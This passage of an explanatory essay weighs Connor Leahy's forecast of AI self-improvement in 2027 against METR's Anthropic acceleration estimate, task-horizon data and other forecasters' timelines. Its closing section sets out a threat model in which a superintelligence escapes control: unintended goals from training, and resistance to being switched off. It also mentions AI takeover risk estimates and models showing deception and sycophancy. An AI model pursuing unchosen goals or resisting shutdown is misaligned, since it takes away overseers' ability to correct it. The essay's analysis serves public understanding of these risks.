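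This favors Leahy's argument, but the measure assumes that longer tasks are harder. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist only an afternoon but depend on years of learning what fails. An AI could complete week-long programming jobs before it could make that choice well. The model could also underestimate progress, because it treats an AI with better taste than any person only as a more efficient worker on an existing task. It leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgement would open up research that people would never have tried. Leahy's own version avoids the objection about task length by assuming an AI as good as the best engineers, but the date then depends on when such an AI arrives.

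### From efficient software to superintelligence

Even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would not necessarily produce a superintelligence. Most of the models count AI workers and barely account for how clever each one is. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. A laboratory could use its efficiency gains to train a more capable model instead of running more copies, but nobody has a good measure of how much a given gain in intelligence improves research ability. Ho and Whitfill think that accounting for this effect could raise or lower r.

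The improvement might also be lopsided. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the economy. An AI can try thousands of changes to a program and keep the best, because it can easily check whether each one makes the program run faster. Business strategies and diplomatic plans are harder to check. Some narrow improvements also run out quickly. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better code can at most double that. AI might improve rapidly only until the easy gains run out, or it might transform mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre at messier work.

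Narrow progress could still spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. Even if the progress didn't spread, an explosion limited to easily checked tasks could make an AI very good at breaking into computers, because a program can check whether an attack has worked. Such an AI might meet the definition of superintelligence in the law Leahy wants, though not his own stricter definition.

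Automating physical work would take longer still. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the journalist Ross Douthat (2025) accepted that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber, but expected another five to ten years before factories were producing them in large numbers, because people would still control the land and the supply chains. His guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, because he thought governments would cut regulations for fear of falling behind China. Leahy's date doesn't depend on who is right, because he places the point of no return before the robots are ready.

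## Is AI research speeding up as fast as a 2027 date requires?

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. This is the best evidence so far for Leahy's date, but it falls short of the process he describes. People still decide what the company works on, and research may stay at double its earlier pace rather than keep accelerating.

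### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

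METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026 and led many forecasters to bring their dates forward. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

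The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, including those of unreleased Anthropic models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

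Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one big jump at Mythos, though the public models alone could be read that way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to choose between that reading and METR's.

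Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company will reach when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic therefore has an interest in whether the speedup is measured as above or below two. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private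 version of that document, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What caused the speed-up

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

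This leaves room for a serious objection. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models went through a very similar change in 2024, when their scores began to rise about twice as fast and then continued in a roughly straight line. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents, which were too weak at the time to be much help. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later.

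Other data support the first half of this argument. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, with the speedup starting around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and again attributed it to reasoning models. If AI agents had then doubled the speed of the whole industry again, the best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

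A larger model could also explain part of the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an early version of Mythos, raises the possibility that Anthropic used more computing power than its usual trend would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. METR had access to the company's computing records and rejected faster growth in computing as the explanation, so this possibility deserves less weight.

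The objection about reasoning is harder to dismiss because it fits the public scores and METR's answer to it is mostly in the part that Anthropic removed. Both accounts could be partly right. A new training method may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI agents may have sustained it since.

### How much faster people would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.

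Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and computing equal weight, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times as much labour, because 3 squared is 9. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates that it takes about four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

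Ten times the labour here is equivalent to each researcher doing everything, from typing to thinking, ten times as fast, which is a bigger gain than having ten times the staff. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

Others have doubted much smaller figures. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treated even a fourfold gain of this kind as very unlikely. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much finished code a day to the company's main software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code is as good as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree with him.

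Employees' own estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey showed very little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a separate survey of technical workers, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

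Programmers have previously misjudged how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well and could use AI on only some of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. People still cite that trial against claims of rapid progress, but it tested the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about today's.

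When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR (2026) therefore thinks AI now probably speeds programmers up, but it has only a poor measurement of how much.

### Longer tasks

METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models.

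METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023 and that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reached 14.5 hours in February 2026. That is almost eight doublings in 35 months, or one about every four and a half months. METR's original study in 2025 had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, so this trend has also become steeper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for the early version of Mythos.

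METR gives only a lower limit for Mythos because it is running short of tasks that are hard enough. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). Beyond that length, the estimate depends on a few long tasks, and a handful of different results can change it by hours. Making new long tasks takes a lot of work because someone has to complete each one first. Having two specialists each complete 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

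A success rate of 50% is also too low for much practical work. Someone who delegates two days of programming and gets a failure half the time has to check everything. If the required success rate is raised to 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 14.5 hours to about one hour. Even work that passes a test may not be usable. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic checks in a standard programming test.

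The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's latest figures on how its agents do with its own researchers' work. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

These results are far below what METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with an extrapolation that gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, at a success rate of 80%. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He concludes that forecasts built on such trends badly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

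The gap is real, but an 80% success rate is a harsh standard for this kind of work. Researchers sometimes make vague or impossible requests, and no employee would complete 80% of those either. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of around two or three hours, which is shorter than METR's by a factor of perhaps five to ten, rather than a hundred.

OpenAI's figures are also rising quickly. Its agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Some of that increase may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks also changed. Naam's evidence therefore better supports claims about how capable today's agents are than claims about how fast they are improving.

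### How much of the work AI does

Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, as Tom's Hardware reported. But coding is only part of research, and Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a broader measure. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully on its own.

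IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, staff messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had automated. Claude was rating its own maker's use of AI and could make the same mistake every month, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

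The index also provides a rough check on Cotra's tenfold estimate. Anthropic weights each task by human working time. If that means the time people would need without AI, removing all human effort from 26% of the work would make staff only about 1.35 times as productive. To reach ten times, AI would have to speed up the other 74% more than sevenfold. That is possible because AI helps with most of that work, but it is a lot to expect while people still lead those tasks.

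OpenAI reports a similar change. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a human researcher worked. By October that had reached 5.7, according to The Rundown AI. Running time shows how much researchers use agents, but not how good the results are. In the six months to July, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

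### Doing research and judging it

AI does best when a program can score the result. In one Anthropic test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 the early version of Mythos had made the code about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware.

Some alignment research can also be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents were given ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reduced all of them. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can find new methods as well as follow instructions. But people had already chosen the faults and decided how to measure them, which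 is often the harder part of research.

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50% and, with only 92 pairs, would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the best model may have had little real judgement.

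Newer models haven't clearly improved. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three of them in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored close to chance, and OpenAI's newest model scored below it. Three months is a short time, and a model that disagrees with experts could in principle be right about a proposal whose merit they missed. The proposals were also about safety, and a model might be better at choosing experiments that raise test scores. Even so, these results give little evidence that judgement is improving as quickly as programming.

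Researchers at OpenAI have a similar impression. In interviews for the company's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), they criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output in the September figures, so people were still deciding what to try.

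### What 2027 would have to show

Leahy's date requires progress to speed up again in 2027. If a new training method caused Anthropic's acceleration, its models' scores should keep rising at the new, faster rate. If AI is increasingly speeding up AI research, scores should rise clearly more in 2027 than they did in 2026. Growth in computing power could have the same effect, so evaluators would have to allow for it.

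Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, which implies a doubling about every nine months. If Cotra is right that methods now improve two and a half to three times as fast, Anthropic's software is doubling in efficiency about every three to three and a half months. Leahy's dates might require ten doublings within 2028. The growth model suggests that the first would then have to take less than roughly four months if r = 2, or two months if r = 1.2. Anthropic would already be fast enough in the first case but not in the second.

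An r of 2 is higher than every central estimate. A measured doubling time of less than two months at the end of 2027 would therefore strongly support Leahy. A doubling time still close to three months would count against him, unless superintelligence needs far fewer than ten doublings.

AI would also have to take over the research work that people now keep. Anthropic's index would need to show Claude doing most of the research without supervision, up from none in August 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the index and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first, and the *TASTE* results give reason to doubt that. Models would need to come much closer to the human score of 77% on tests like *TASTE*, and agents would need to finish weeks-long projects with few interventions.

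OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about three months after Leahy's 18-month period ends, and that system would still work under human supervision. Companies often miss such targets, although by its own measurements OpenAI met its target for an AI research intern.

Someone outside the companies would also have to see the figures. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If it lets them publish how much of each new model's design and training was done by AI, and how long each model took, the public could follow the process Leahy describes as it happens. If Anthropic redacts those figures as heavily as it did METR's evidence, people outside the company might not know by the end of 2027 whether fast self-improvement has begun.

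## What dates do other forecasters give, and why do they disagree?

At the start of 2026, Leahy's dates would have looked early even to most people who worry about AI. By November, several well-known forecasters had given dates close to his, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Others still think it will probably take more than a decade. Forecasters are often dating different events, and an AI that can replace a company's programmers may come years before one that can replace everybody. Nearly all the forecasters who give early dates assume that nobody will deliberately slow the companies down.

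### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures they considered would be slower.

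The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 15% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029 because the total doesn't pass 50% until then. Lifland, another co-author, says in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that readers find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That probably helps explain why the year in the title became much better known than the medians.

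The group then moved its dates later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had given superhuman coders a substantial chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but Lifland moved his forecast later in May after feedback on the model. FutureSearch, a more cautious forecasting company that worked on the original project, says that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards its position during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in early 2026.

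By then they were forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models had done better on METR's tests than the forecasters had expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he now thought an automated coder would need to complete one-year tasks with 80% reliability, rather than three-year tasks.

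In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and by August they put it between 70% and 90%. At 80%, the same arithmetic gives roughly mid-2027 to autumn 2028, which is close to Leahy's timetable. But this calculation assumes that computing power and staff keep growing as before, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both to slow.

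In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) included a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. They take the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtract one to get the gain over working without AI, and assume that this gain doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the factor for an automated coder at 20. With these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

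The date depends heavily on the doubling time. It moves to November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, a rate that Anthropic's staff surveys would support, and to early 2029 if it is seven months. Staff estimated their own speed in those surveys, which programmers have badly misjudged before, so the calculation is much less exact than its result suggests.

After weighing several methods, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for the arrival of the automated coder, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland also gave a one in ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

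Twelve weeks later, all of them expected a harder milestone to arrive sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development substantially. This means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

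METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters calculated from it that AI alone was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They were right to take such a surprise seriously, but it also means their model had failed, and they had not yet worked out why. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

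They also extended the recent trend in research taste, which gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's index of automated work gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own speedup gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. In a typical one of these runs, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the newest models' poor results on *TASTE*. Most of the methods also rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from several companies.

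### Christiano, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Irving

On 16 November, Paul Christiano told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He meant systems "much better than humans at almost everything", with which people could hardly compete. He put the risk of AI taking over within the year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, later ran safety at the US government's AI institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast is close to the claim in the headline about Leahy, which gave no probability.

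Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks some people have gone too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He calls a point of no return during 2027 "a realistic possibility, although unlikely". That is noticeably less likely than Leahy's "quite possible", at least on its more alarming reading. According to a heading in the same article, Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, which presumably means he thinks it more likely than not.

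The clearest account of why informed people disagree is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which Patel (2026) published on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert is more likely than not before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

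Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over how much AI could speed up its own progress with a fixed amount of computing power and data. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research, most likely in 2027, and to use the same resources so much better that progress accelerates. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that this feedback loop would last through many large improvements. His earlier estimate of r, from computer chess, was 0.83, which is below the level at which software progress speeds itself up.

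Patel summarizes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo's own claim in the conversation is a little weaker. He calls it "slightly more likely than not" that AI research will be fully automated that year, and allows for 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence would have to come afterwards, so the probability he gives it by the end of 2027 should be lower still.

Erdil still expects a lot from AI. By the end of 2027, he thinks it will beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even 20% is high enough to require a serious plan.

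Geoffrey Irving, who runs research at a non-profit called Resolution, has an intermediate forecast. He was previously a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. On 29 June 2026 he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He also said it could take 10 to 20 years, and hoped it would. That was more than four months before METR's report, so he may well have revised his forecast.

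| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | About late June 2026 | Fast self-improvement begins | "Quite possible" by the end of 2027 |
| Leahy | About late June 2026 | Superintelligence | Probably by the end of 2028 |
| Irving | 29 June 2026 | Superintelligence | Roughly mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
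| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

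Leahy's date for superintelligence is a little earlier than Irving's and later than some of November's forecasts, so he is no longer an outlier among people who study this question closely. But they are a small group who read each other's work, and many of them reacted to the same report.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach far more people and give much later dates. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, so researchers' forecasts were already changing quickly before the latest models existed.

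The wording of the question can change the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the same survey asked about automating all human labour, the median date was 69 years later, in 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every possible task should be able to do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The respondents may have been thinking about laws and customs when asked about jobs, or perhaps few of them had a settled date in mind.

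A later survey already looks badly wrong on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast, although formal validation could take several years.

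The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which regularly asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to make predictions about AI. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century", an effect comparable to electricity's but far short of humans losing control of the world in 2027.

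Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This supports Leahy's claim that concern has spread beyond campaigners, but it is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because a researcher could want to slow down while expecting it in 2045.

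Researchers widely accept the mechanism behind his warning. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed greatly about when it would happen and how fast. They expected AI to help with programming first, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually run whole research cycles.

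### Who has forecast well so far

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well.

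Todd made the same mistake himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

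These results are a reason to be wary of late dates that rest on the authority of surveys or superforecasters, but they are weaker support for a date as early as 2027. Todd traces many of the misses to the single error of expecting that the faster progress since 2024 might fade. Correcting that error moves all the forecasts earlier, but it doesn't show that progress will accelerate again. Most of the questions were also about test scores, and nobody knows what score would indicate an automated AI researcher.

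Forecasters were much more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and it has had none.

### How well the sceptics' arguments have survived

Sceptics often argued that AI could only recombine what people had already written, so original discoveries were far off. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress on open problems in mathematics, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the argument has failed as a general claim about originality.

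The evidence better supports a narrower version of this claim, that research judgement may take far longer to automate than work a program can check. R&D World describes a recent test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, a $3,000 budget for running models, GPU credits and open access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

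The agents did all the engineering on two papers without help, but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors clearly rejected both results. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, kept going after reaching a dead end, responded unimaginatively when a research design didn't work, and lost track of their instructions. A second trial with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the same faults.

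Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But the result agrees with *TASTE* and with what OpenAI's researchers say about their agents' judgement, so this argument still has force at the end of 2026. Irving regards it as the largest uncertainty in his forecast but thinks people give it too much weight. He argues that current systems are already good at so much of AI research and software engineering that a rapid transition is plausible. If he is right, a laboratory could automate enough of the remaining work for progress to accelerate even while AI's judgement remained uneven.

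Nobody has refuted Erdil's doubt about self-improvement on a fixed supply of hardware either, mainly because nobody has tested it. Anthropic's progress sped up while the company was adding computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but did not show that progress would continue if that growth stopped. The new evidence is a reason to raise the probability of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show how long one would last.

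The best-known case for a much slower transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate the invention of a technology from its spread through the economy. Electric motors did little for factories until owners had rearranged their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations change slowly and because, in fields such as medicine, people need good evidence before they trust a machine with decisions.

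This view fits with the lack of any large effect on employment or economic output, and with Irving's opinion that people have barely learned to use existing models. He thinks that if companies stopped training new ones, users could keep finding better ways to use the old ones for ten years. Revenue and use have grown faster than forecasters expected, although from a low base. People were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%.

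But the companies that make AI adopt it much faster than hospitals or factories do, as Anthropic's index of automated work shows. An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory wouldn't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that AI will probably become superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading. He notes that in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the remaining distance to the best human minds is smaller. The normal-technology argument is therefore a strong objection to predictions of sudden economic change, but a fairly weak one to Leahy's date for self-improvement.

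### Where the disagreement comes from

The three main causes of disagreement affect the dates in different ways, and only two of them can be compared in years.

| Cause | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Two wordings in the 2023 survey, as described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | A median of 2047 or 2116 |
| Speed of self-improvement | Kokotajlo and Erdil on an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% or about 20% |
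| Pace of adoption | Kokotajlo on robots after superintelligence; Narayanan and Kapoor on AI in the economy | A few years or several decades |

The largest gap between forecasts comes from differing definitions, but these explain little of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who were discussing the same event. Their probabilities differ by a factor of about two and a half. Evidence from 2027 could narrow that difference, since a laboratory that had automated its research would soon find out whether progress was accelerating.

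Leahy's date for superintelligence hardly depends on how quickly AI is adopted, but his point of no return partly does, because it assumes that AI has already spread through much of the economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, that won't have happened by the end of 2027. The point of no return could then come that soon only if a system inside a laboratory became impossible to control before the rest of the world had come to rely on it.

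## Would a superintelligence escape human control?

Leahy thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, whoever built it and however good their intentions. He set out the argument in his interviews with Everlast AI and Democracy Now!, and it has four premises:

1. Developers do not understand what their models compute.
2. Training does not reliably give a model the goals its developers intend.
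3. Anyone who has one superintelligence can copy it, and the copies would outcompete people in business, science and war.
4. People could not switch it off, any more than they could switch off a large company.

If all of this is true, people would share the world with something more powerful than themselves, whose aims they had not chosen, and they could not undo the mistake. The argument depends on both training and shutdown failing, because a superintelligence would be much less dangerous if either it reliably pursued what people want or people could switch it off. Not understanding how a model works matters mainly because it removes one way of finding a bad goal in time.

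### What developers understand

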